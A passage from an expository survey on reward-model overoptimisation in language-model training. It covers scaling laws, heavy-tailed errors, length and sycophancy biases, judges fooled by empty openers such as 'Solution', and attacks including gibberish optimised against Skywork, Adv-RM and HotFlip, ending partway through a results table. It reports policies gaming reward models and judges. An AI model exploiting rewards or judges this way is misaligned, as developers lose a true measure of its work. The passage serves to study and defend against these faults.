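These methods overoptimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Models with a weak constraint on KL divergence often did best after only a quarter of the training data.

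The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Model size may matter more here than it did for Gao and colleagues' policies because the policy is also the reward model, and larger reward models were more robust in their experiments too.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the comparisons determine. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. A policy that gives A and B equal probability minimises the DPO loss. So does a policy that always gives C, which nobody has judged, because the loss depends only on how A compares with B.

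### How far the data can take an optimiser

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use, the best achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

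Their theory treats the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose which answers to compare. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant. Under these assumptions, no method can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The K in this formula reflects the limit on optimisation, because moving a policy by K nats can't raise the average of a normally distributed reward by more than σ√(2K). The other term reflects the limit on information. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

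The paper concludes that developers should let K grow in line with log(pM), because optimising less wastes some of the data and optimising more risks overoptimisation. Since best-of-n's KL divergence is roughly log n, ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many draws. However, the benefit grows only with the square root of log M, which rises by about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

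To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this score, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

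A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and did slightly better when the researchers added noise to the smallest proxy's labels. The results clearly show that returns diminish sharply, but the exact formula is less certain. The researchers tested reinforcement learning only in an idealised form, by reweighting a fixed set of answers, and used no human preferences.

The theory's independence assumption is also strong. A reward model can use comparisons of some answers to learn about similar answers that nobody compared, and the fraction p accounts for this only crudely. The formula also describes the best a policy can achieve with the data. It levels off as K grows, whereas the gold score of a policy that keeps maximising a flawed proxy can fall.

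### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually train reward models to be accurate on answers from the starting policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that this can leave room for large losses. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on answers from the starting policy π₀. Let C measure how far a better policy π* departs from π₀:

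C = average, over answers y from π*, of π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

For any method of choosing answers, there is a combination of true rewards and reward model for which the method falls short of such a better policy by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

Suppose the better policy always gives one excellent answer, which the starting policy gives once in 10,000 attempts. Then C is 10,000. Even if the typical error ε is only 0.01, the loss can be at least 0.25, or 25 times the typical error. An average can hide such problems. In the worked example, a faulty answer has a squared error of 144, but faulty answers are so rare that they raise the average squared error only from 1 to about 1.014.

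This worst-case result shows that a bad combination exists, not that developers are likely to encounter one. But Huang and colleagues also proved that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a certain threshold, and they observed this on grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose with the first extra draws and then declined, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

Reinforcement learning can be less sensitive to rare errors than best-of-n. Best-of-n selects a faulty answer the first time it draws one, but in reinforcement learning an answer's influence on each update is proportional to its current probability. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified policy, errors on sufficiently improbable answers have almost no effect on training. This holds even if the algorithm takes every possible answer into account, so the result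 doesn't depend on the bad ones never being sampled.

However, the threshold for "sufficiently improbable" shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the theorem offers little reassurance about long runs. It also covers only a single prompt and a policy much simpler than a neural network.

Shang and colleagues found that some of the reward model's errors help. A policy can get stuck giving a common but mediocre answer, because the answer's high probability gives it a large influence on training. If the reward model scores that answer too low, the policy shifts away from it and may find a better one sooner.

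Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still improve the policy very slowly, if it gives the policy's likely answers nearly equal scores. A much less accurate model may improve the policy faster if it scores those answers further apart.

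### Heavy-tailed errors

In theory, an optimiser can also exploit a reward model while staying very close to the starting policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this depends on how often the model makes very large errors. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, so very large ones are exceptionally rare.

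Suppose the starting policy's chance of giving an answer that scores above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. It then scores above 1,000 only one time in a billion. Increasing that probability to 1% raises the average score by at least about 10, yet the KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.15 nats, because so few answers are affected. Increasing the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 instead gives as large a gain with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With ever more extreme scores, the same gain is possible at an arbitrarily small divergence.

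This strategy fails when the tail is light. If the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), answers that score above 1,000 are so rare that making them 1% of the policy's output adds about 10 nats of KL divergence. Targeting even higher scores doesn't reduce the divergence, because each extra point makes the answers rarer by the same factor.

From this, Kwa and colleagues derived two results. If the true value is light-tailed but the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence and almost no improvement in true value. If the errors and the true value are instead both light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the best policy's true value grow without limit.

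The result about heavy tails shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. The authors think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence. They consider the danger greater when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to keep it near a target. Capping the score would rule out the extreme case but may not suit some tasks. If a stock-trading agent's reward has a ceiling, for instance, a huge gain can earn it no more reward than a large one.

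Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a language model, and most of the results looked light-tailed. They also searched one model directly for high-scoring text. The text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A more powerful search might do better, but these reward models showed no clear sign of the extreme failure.

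That leaves the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments unexplained. If the reward models' errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, more optimisation should have kept improving the answers. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are related. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad answers perfectly but make large, unbiased errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores would then go to mediocre answers that the model overrates, and extreme optimisation would select those over excellent ones.

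Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what happens when the two are related. Suppose true value and error are both normally distributed, with variances a and b and covariance c. Each extra point of score then brings, on average,

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points of true value. In the worked example without the fault, a and b are 1 and c is 0, which gives one half. Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that optimisation keeps improving true value as long as it varies more than the error does.

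If the error varies more than true value and tends to be high when true value is low, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, true value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. But in this model true value either keeps rising or keeps falling as the score increases, so the model can't produce the rise followed by a fall that Gao and colleagues observed. That pattern requires the relation between score and true value to change as optimisation moves into unfamiliar answers.

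Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that lighter-tailed errors aren't always safer. In one family of examples, the largest errors occur on the worst answers, so maximising the score drives true value down to its minimum, and lighter-tailed errors make it fall faster. Kwa and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in language models if the features that cause large overestimates are also ones people dislike.

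## What optimisers find in reward models and judges

Optimisers exploit faults that range from slightly overrating long answers to scoring gibberish above good ones. Some of the mild faults are hard to remove because they involve features that often accompany quality.

### Length, confidence and agreement

Longer answers are often better, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. A policy can then raise its score by adding words, which is far easier than adding information. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call this the most common form of reward hacking. Optimisation amplifies surface features, such as length, politeness and formatting, that correlate with high scores but don't cause success at the task.

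Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for such faults in five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of public rankings. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. A model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it is padded. The older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was unpadded, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models instead preferred the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

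The models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Between two wrong answers, all five models tended to score the confident one higher, so a policy trained on their scores would get higher scores by sounding sure, whether or not it was right.

To test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, the researchers kept only questions that a model judged correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a pattern from the network's internal activity worked for length and hedging but did not fix sycophancy. Reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right.

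Written principles don't necessarily prevent sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma compared answers using Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still rewarded sycophancy.

Surface features are easy to measure but harder to separate from quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters and paragraph breaks. To separate such features from quality, *BiasReducer* (2026) uses pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted. A reward model that always prefers the longer answer will get those pairs wrong.

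Correcting one fault can also push a policy towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small language model with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. Their reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranks first on the accuracy test that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues introduced in *RewardBench 2* (2025). This training alone didn't change the policy's confidence or factual accuracy. When the researchers also subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage.

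### Phrases and symbols that win credit

A policy can learn to fool a judge without anyone setting out to attack it, even when the judge has the simpler task of comparing responses with a correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B saw each question and judged whether the policy's response matched a reference answer. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct.

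Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty responses of this sort, such as a colon or a blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them. The worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one question set. The table gives agreement with people as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The researchers measured it on 500 ordinary responses, but not for every judge.

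| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | not measured | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | not measured | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, a specialised judge | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |

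Claude 4 Sonnet did worst on a single blank space, which it accepted as a correct answer to more than half of a set of high-school mathematics problems. Developers have since replaced most of the general-purpose models tested with stronger ones, which may do better. But larger judges were not always more reliable in this test. Qwen2.5-72B accepted about five times as many empty responses as the 7-billion-parameter version.

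Agreement with people didn't guarantee robustness either. Qwen2.5-72B and the specialised judge agreed with people almost equally often, yet one accepted two-thirds of the empty responses and the other about 1%. The agreement test missed this difference because it used genuine attempts at the questions.

Having the judge reason step by step and take a majority vote over five verdicts didn't reliably help. On school mathematics, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average error from 13% to 88%, though it cut Qwen2.5-72B's from 51% to 5% on a set of factual and commonsense questions. Hiding the question from the judge worked better. Qwen2.5-72B's error on school mathematics fell from 88% to zero, perhaps because the judge had been checking whether the reference answered the question instead of whether the response matched the reference. But its error fell only from 62% to 50% on open-ended reasoning questions,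 which a judge often needs to see to assess the answers.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a new judge with 20,000 extra examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labelled wrong. It accepted 0.1% of the empty responses, none of which had appeared in its training, and agreed with people as often as GPT-4o did. This is a good result, but the test used only ten fixed responses, and a policy trained against the new judge could search for others that it accepts.

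### Gibberish that outscores good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) showed that a reward model can also give very high scores to meaningless text. Their main target was the same top-ranked Skywork model.

In one experiment, researchers had a language model write answers to ordinary requests, then turned the answers into nonsense by replacing each token with another according to a fixed random scheme. They used reinforcement learning to train the language model to raise the reward model's score for the nonsense. The attack used only these scores, not the reward model's weights.

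By the end of training, the attacker's nonsense responses averaged a score of +43.78 on 100 test requests, while reference answers from GPT-5 averaged +17.48. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap of 26.3 points implies odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the nonsense. All 800 nonsense responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same request. One request was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's response repeated strings such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages, and scored +43.75 against GPT-5's +30.63.

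Unfamiliar text usually scores badly, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the high scores. Sequences of random tokens averaged −3.42, and none beat a GPT-5 answer. The attacker's output before training is a closer comparison, because it had passed through the same scheme. It averaged −18.15, and only about 1% of the responses beat GPT-5. The search found rare exceptions to this pattern, which limits what developers can learn by scoring random text, as Kwa and colleagues did.

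The attack also worked with a second token-replacement scheme and against a second reward model. The second scheme averaged +33.64 against the original target. Against another Skywork model, built on Qwen, the two schemes averaged +14.81 and +16.86, compared with +8.12 for GPT-5 and −7.94 for random tokens.

Some of the gibberish worked only at full length. With the second scheme, the first 1,792 tokens of a response scored about +7, and the remaining 256 raised the score above +30. Training rewarded the attacker only for complete responses, of at most 2,048 tokens, so it did not push the attacker to make shorter versions score well. A developer who tested only fragments would have missed the fault.

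### What the attack shows about ordinary training

In the experiment, a standard training algorithm found very large errors in a leading reward model using only the model's scores. Ordinary training might not find them, because the attacker had two advantages that most policies lack.

First, token replacement let the attacker start with fluent sentences and turn them into nonsense. An ordinary policy would have to write the nonsense itself before training could reinforce it.

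The attack also ran without a KL penalty. With the usual training objective and a β of 0.02, an advantage of 26.3 points can offset at most 1,315 nats of KL divergence, or about 0.64 per token in a 2,048-token answer. If the starting model gave each token of the nonsense a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty for a policy that always wrote it would be about 280 points, more than ten times the advantage. Repetition would reduce the penalty somewhat, because language models predict repeated strings more easily. But some training runs use no KL penalty, including most of those by Gao and colleagues.

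Gibberish is also easy to notice. A person who reads a few outputs will see it and can stop the run, but may mistake overconfidence or flattery for good work.

Ordinary training runs give mixed evidence. Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy against the same Skywork model, and it kept its accuracy until they added a length penalty, but the policy was small and they trained it for only 600 steps. In the run that led to Zhao and colleagues' study, the policy collapsed into producing empty openers, although no attacker was involved. Those openers were much easier for it to reach than gibberish, because language models often begin answers that way.

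### Earlier cases from translation and protein design

Researchers had seen similar failures in other fields. BLEURT is a neural network that scores a translation by comparing it with a human translation. Its scores match people's ratings better than those of older methods that count shared words. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained ordinary translation systems further to raise their BLEURT scores.

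The English-to-German system's average BLEURT score rose by 15%, while its standard word-matching score fell to zero and its translations became useless. For more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced one of two nearly identical remarks about a hotel's excellent location and obliging staff, regardless of the source text. BLEURT gave this text 0.87, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1, when the correct translation was "123".

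Hotel reviews were common in the translation system's training data, so it could easily produce such sentences. Yan and colleagues suspect that related data also led BLEURT to overrate them. Training on BARTScore, another learned metric, made a German-to-English system write "Mallorca!" repeatedly. Training on two others, COMET and UniTE, caused no such collapse, so learned metrics differ in how well they withstand optimisation.

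In protein design, a laboratory experiment can test whether a high score is accurate. AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids and gives the prediction a confidence score. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) started with random sequences and changed them step by step until AlphaFold2 predicted a symmetrical structure with high confidence. They then produced 150 of the designs in bacteria. Almost none yielded a useful amount of soluble protein, and the few that did all lacked the intended properties.

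The researchers suspected that their search had found adversarial sequences. To test this, they kept the predicted shapes but wrote new sequences for them with a separate network, described in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2022). This time, 71 of 96 designs produced plenty of protein, and the median yield rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per litre. Seven designs formed crystals good enough for the researchers to determine their structures, all of which closely matched the predictions.

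The original search had therefore found good shapes but bad sequences for them, and AlphaFold2's score didn't identify the bad sequences. A second structure predictor, RoseTTAFold, mostly did. Its predictions had low confidence for most of the original sequences, but it predicted the intended structure for almost all of the new ones.

### What benchmark rank tells a buyer

The Skywork model scores 84.1 out of 100 on RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts in six categories, including mathematics, safety and factual accuracy. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one good answer from four, so guessing would score 25. The same model favoured a user's wrong answer 31% of the time in Fein and colleagues' test and scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers in Zhang and colleagues' attack.

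A high benchmark rank is still useful for choosing among a few answers. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on a range of tasks, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' benchmark scores, though picking the best of 16 is only light optimisation.

Benchmark rank predicted reinforcement learning results much less well. In tests with 17 reward models, those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies when the policy and reward model were built from the same base model. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they were built from a different base model than the policy. The researchers advise developers to apply a top-ranked model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the top-ranked model itself.

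A benchmark can also reward shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) found that length and formatting partly predict which RewardBench 2 answers are wrong, so a reward model could gain points by relying on them. The prediction works best in the category that tests whether answers stay on topic, where the Skywork model scores 98.4. The analysis didn't test whether any reward model uses these clues.

A reward model can be more robust than another but less accurate, so comparing accuracy alone can lead to choosing the wrong one for training a policy. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), a reward model trained on adversarial examples predicted held-out preferences less well than an ordinary one, but the policies trained with it were better.

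Adding more questions to a benchmark wouldn't solve this problem. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has removed a fault or moved it elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed included the evidence needed to tell which had happened. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward model from at least two different starting policies, then checking the results for changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. A buyer can test a reward model in the same way before using it, provided the test optimises at least as hard as the planned training.

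## Training reward models on the inputs that fool them

In adversarial training, developers search for answers that the reward model overrates, label them as bad, add them to the human comparisons and train the model again. The version for image classifiers described earlier allows only small changes to an input, so reward models need a broader definition of the problem.

### Preparing for the worst policy

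Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose choosing the reward model that solves

minimise over R̂: maximum over π of | V(π, R) − V(π, R̂) |

Here R is the true reward, R̂ is the reward model, and V(π, R) is the average reward that policy π's outputs earn under R. The inner maximum finds the policy whose average reward under R̂ is furthest from its average reward under R. The outer minimum selects the reward model that makes this gap smallest.

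Ordinary training reduces the average loss on the available comparisons, which can be a very different aim from the min-max objective. The rare fault in the earlier worked example, a score of 10 for an answer worth −2, barely affected accuracy. But a policy that always gives that answer has a gap of 12 between its score and its true worth, while the largest ordinary error among 10,000 answers is typically about 4. Under the min-max objective, the fault therefore matters more than all the reward model's other errors.

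The formula assumes that the true and learned rewards share a scale. Comparisons between answers don't establish a shared scale, so in practice developers can only check the differences between answers' scores. The formula also weights underrated and overrated answers equally, although a policy can exploit only the overrated ones.

Nobody can solve the problem exactly, because that would require knowing the true reward of everything a policy might write. Dann and colleagues suggest approximating a solution by repeating a series of steps. Developers train a reward model on all the human feedback so far, train a policy to maximise the reward model's score, show the policy's outputs to people, add their corrections to the data and start again.

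How much this guarantees depends on the data. If no policy under consideration gives any answer more than κ times as often as it occurs in the data, the worst gap is at most κ times the reward model's average error on the data. For example, if a policy always gives an answer that makes up a millionth of the data, κ is at least a million, so even an average error of 0.01 gives a bound of at least 10,000. If the answer never occurs in the data, there is no guarantee. The loop should help because it adds the kinds of answers that policies drift towards.

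The experiments in the paper used simulated physics instead of language models. An agent trained in a learned simulator exploits the simulator's errors much as a policy exploits a reward model's. In five control tasks, the initial data underrepresented the most difficult situations, such as collisions and joint limits. Collecting new data where the simulator was most wrong reduced its error in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. For a simulated pendulum, error in the difficult situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The method could also get corrections from the true physics whenever it needed them, whereas the developer of a reward model has to get them from people.

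The min-max objective also implies that a fair test of a new reward model requires a new search for exploits, using that model's scores. A model that withstands old exploits may still be vulnerable to others.

### An attacker guided by a second reward model

In the loop that Dann and colleagues describe, the policy only tries to score well, and finds errors as a by-product. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to look for errors directly and used a second reward model in place of people. Their method, Adv-RM, starts with an ordinary chatbot and uses reinforcement learning to raise this quantity:

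R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) is above T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

R₁ is the reward model under attack and R₂ is the second one. T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives the original chatbot's answers to prompt x, and C is a constant large enough that answers scoring below T(x) always earn less than answers scoring above it.

The researchers tried values of λ between 8 and 12. With λ at 10 and a threshold of zero, an answer that scores 0.5 on R₁ and −3 on R₂ receives a reward of 30.5, while one that scores 3 on R₁ and 2 on R₂ receives −17. The attacker therefore needs only a slightly above-average score from the target, and gains most by making the second model's score as low as possible.

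A filter then discards weak attacks. It keeps an answer only if R₁ scores it above the threshold and the two models disagree at least 1.96 standard deviations more than they do on the chatbot's original answers. In a simulated test, the full method succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 73% without the filter, 16% when the two models had equal weight, and 0% without the threshold.

Each surviving answer becomes the rejected half of a new training pair. The preferred half is an ordinary answer from the original chatbot that scores above the chatbot's average. No person checks the labels, so the method relies on the attack nearly always producing worse answers than the ordinary ones. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model, added what they found and trained again.

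To check the attack on existing reward models, four people compared pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced them. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored one answer higher and the people preferred the other. The table also gives results for TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, and for an ordinary policy that the researchers trained for too long. With 50 pairs per method, most percentages have a standard error of 5 or 6 points.

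| Reward model under attack | Adv-RM | Overtrained policy | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% |

Language-model judges sometimes missed the failures. Llama 3 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, while people confirmed 83%. Bukharin and colleagues think the adversarial answers may have fooled the judges too. A developer who uses a judge to measure robustness could therefore overestimate it if the judge shares a weakness with the reward model.

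Each reward model had its own faults. The Skywork model, for example, gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so developers can't rely on a shared collection of exploits.

### Ordinary training is a weak attack

The overtrained policy is a useful comparison because it resembles what a developer would get by simply letting training run. Bukharin and colleagues studied it more closely in a simulated setting, with the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model as the gold reward and 8-billion-parameter proxies trained on its preferences. They counted an answer as a strict failure when the proxy scored it above the original chatbot's average but the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below.

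An ordinary policy gave its best results after 50 steps of training. Overtrained to 150 steps, it still gave mostly good answers, with quirks such as too much formatting. It produced strict failures in only 2.9% of cases on training prompts and 1.3% on new ones. Adv-RM, taking the most promising of four attempts per prompt, produced them in 93% and 100% of cases.

At a rate of 2.9%, people would have to read about 35,000 answers to find 1,000 strict failures. A loop that relies on ordinary policies to expose errors would therefore need a lot of labelling, and a developer who read a few dozen outputs might see no severe failures.

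The low rate is also mildly reassuring, because an ordinary policy seldom reached these reward models' severe faults even when it trained for three times too long. Adv-RM's success rate measures how easily a dedicated search can find a fault, and is weak evidence of how often normal training will. Longer runs and more capable policies could make normal training find faults more often.

### When disagreement between reward models is informative

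Adv-RM treats disagreement between reward models as a sign that an answer is bad. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with two proxy reward models that differed only in the random order of their training data. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on the original chatbot's answers, so disagreement barely predicted quality there. The correlation was −0.70 on the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much larger.

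A likely reason is that small disagreements come from chance differences between training runs. Both models were trained on similar answers, and either might score a good one slightly wrong. Large disagreements tend to occur on answers unlike anything in the data, so training hasn't made the two models agree on them. Most text of that kind is worse than what a chatbot normally writes.

Disagreement can therefore help find extreme failures, but it is a poor guide to the quality of ordinary answers. This is why Bukharin and colleagues doubt the value of penalising every disagreement while a policy trains.

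The method can't find errors that both models make. Suppose both overrate flattery by 2 points. With λ at 10, flattery adds 2 to the first term of the attacker's reward and subtracts 20 through the second, so training steers the attacker away from it. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share such errors, because they learn the same habits from the same people. Plausible examples include overrating length, confidence and agreement with the user, which are also the errors that an ordinary policy finds most easily.

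Using a very different second model reduces the problem. The attacks on the Skywork and 340-billion-parameter models used the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model as R₂, which was trained differently from the Skywork target. The gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues avoids the problem by using only the target's score. It also isn't limited to natural language, so it can find faults that Adv-RM's attacker would probably miss.

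### What the retrained reward models were worth

Policies trained with the new reward models kept improving on the original chatbot for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with ordinary reward models. In the simulated setting, however, the best gold score was only slightly higher, and the main benefit was a slower decline after the peak. A developer who knew exactly when to stop training would gain little, but developers usually don't know, because they can't see the true reward.

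The RewardBench score barely changed, rising from 83.3 to 84.0, so the standard accuracy test would have missed most of the improvement.

Two rounds of adversarial training tripled the compute used. Ordinary training took 224 GPU-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each adversarial round added another 224 hours to train an attacker and then a new reward model, bringing the total to 672.

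Using more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the examples were too similar, so the reward model overfit to them. This limits how far the method can scale, since an attacker that keeps finding variations on one exploit adds little new information.

In Adv-RM, the researchers trained a new attacker against each new reward model. After two rounds the attacker no longer succeeded, and they stopped. But every attacker used the same search method, which depended on a second reward model, so a different method might still find exploits.

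### Cheaper changes to the training data

Some methods avoid the work of running an attacker by making extra training examples according to a fixed rule. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, built new comparisons by reusing answers to other prompts. An answer written for the prompt is labeled better than one that wasn't, and two answers written for other prompts are labeled a tie.

In the new training pairs, if the prompt is about tax, a short answer about tax beats a long, neatly formatted answer about baking bread, and two answers about bread tie whatever their length. This makes features unrelated to the prompt, such as bold type or a stock opening, less useful for predicting the winner. The researchers started with 700,000 comparisons and added the new pairs that their first reward model judged badly, which brought the total to 2.4 million.

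RewardBench accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on difficult conversations, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The best of 64 answers was also shorter, averaging 1,770 characters instead of 2,992, and did better in length-corrected comparisons with GPT-4.

To test robustness, Liu and colleagues planted an exploit. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data, then to some of the best-of-n candidates. The new reward model chose answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary one. But the researchers chose the exploit in advance, and it was the kind their method removes. The method has no obvious effect on faults that depend on the prompt, such as agreeing with a user's mistake.

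Bukharin and colleagues found this approach a strong competitor to Adv-RM when they trained policies, though training was less stable. They also attacked an ordinary reward model with mismatched answers, and none of them fooled it. Training on random answers can reduce a reward model's errors, but such answers don't expose the severe faults that a search finds.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) used paraphrases to train reward models in *reWordBench*. They first altered RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change the correct ranking, such as adding typing errors or putting the text in quotation marks, and found that leading reward models often changed their preferences. For example, all the incorrect mathematics answers in the benchmark formatted the final result differently from the correct ones. When the researchers swapped the formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%.

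They then trained a reward model with an extra penalty

α · (R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

where ỹ is a paraphrase of answer y and α sets the strength of the penalty. On difficult conversations, the alterations now reduced accuracy by 8.7 percentage points instead of 16.6. More than half of this improvement came from a lower starting point, because accuracy on the original questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the altered questions rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, which is a real but smaller gain. With the new reward model, a Llama judge preferred the resulting answers in up to 59% of comparisons.

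None of the 28 alterations used the reward model's scores. Wu and colleagues expected attacks tailored to a particular model to do more damage.

### Which defences carry over to other attacks

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin tested paraphrase training and several other defences against attacks that use the target model's scores. They studied both reward models and the models that search engines use to find and rank text.

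Three of the attacks edit a rejected answer until it outscores the preferred one. The simplest introduces typing errors and repeats, deletes or swaps words. HotFlip uses the reward model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace, so it needs access to the weights. The third uses a language model to generate replacement words that fit the context. Each search tries 256 edited versions per step, for up to 512 steps. A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises at all.

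Most of the defences penalise the reward model whenever a damaged copy y′ outscores the original answer y:

penalty = max(0, R(x, y′) − R(x, y))²

Damaging an answer shouldn't improve it, so training a reward model to score the damaged version lower requires no human label or second reward model. Another defence, taken from image classification, slightly shifts the numbers that represent each token in the direction that most increases the loss. The combined method uses all the defences except paraphrases.

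The table shows how often each attack succeeded against a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The last column gives the average number of steps the suggested-word attack took, counting each failure as 512 steps.

| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip | Suggested words | Inserted sentence | Steps, suggested words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 95% | 99% | 2.3% | 49 |
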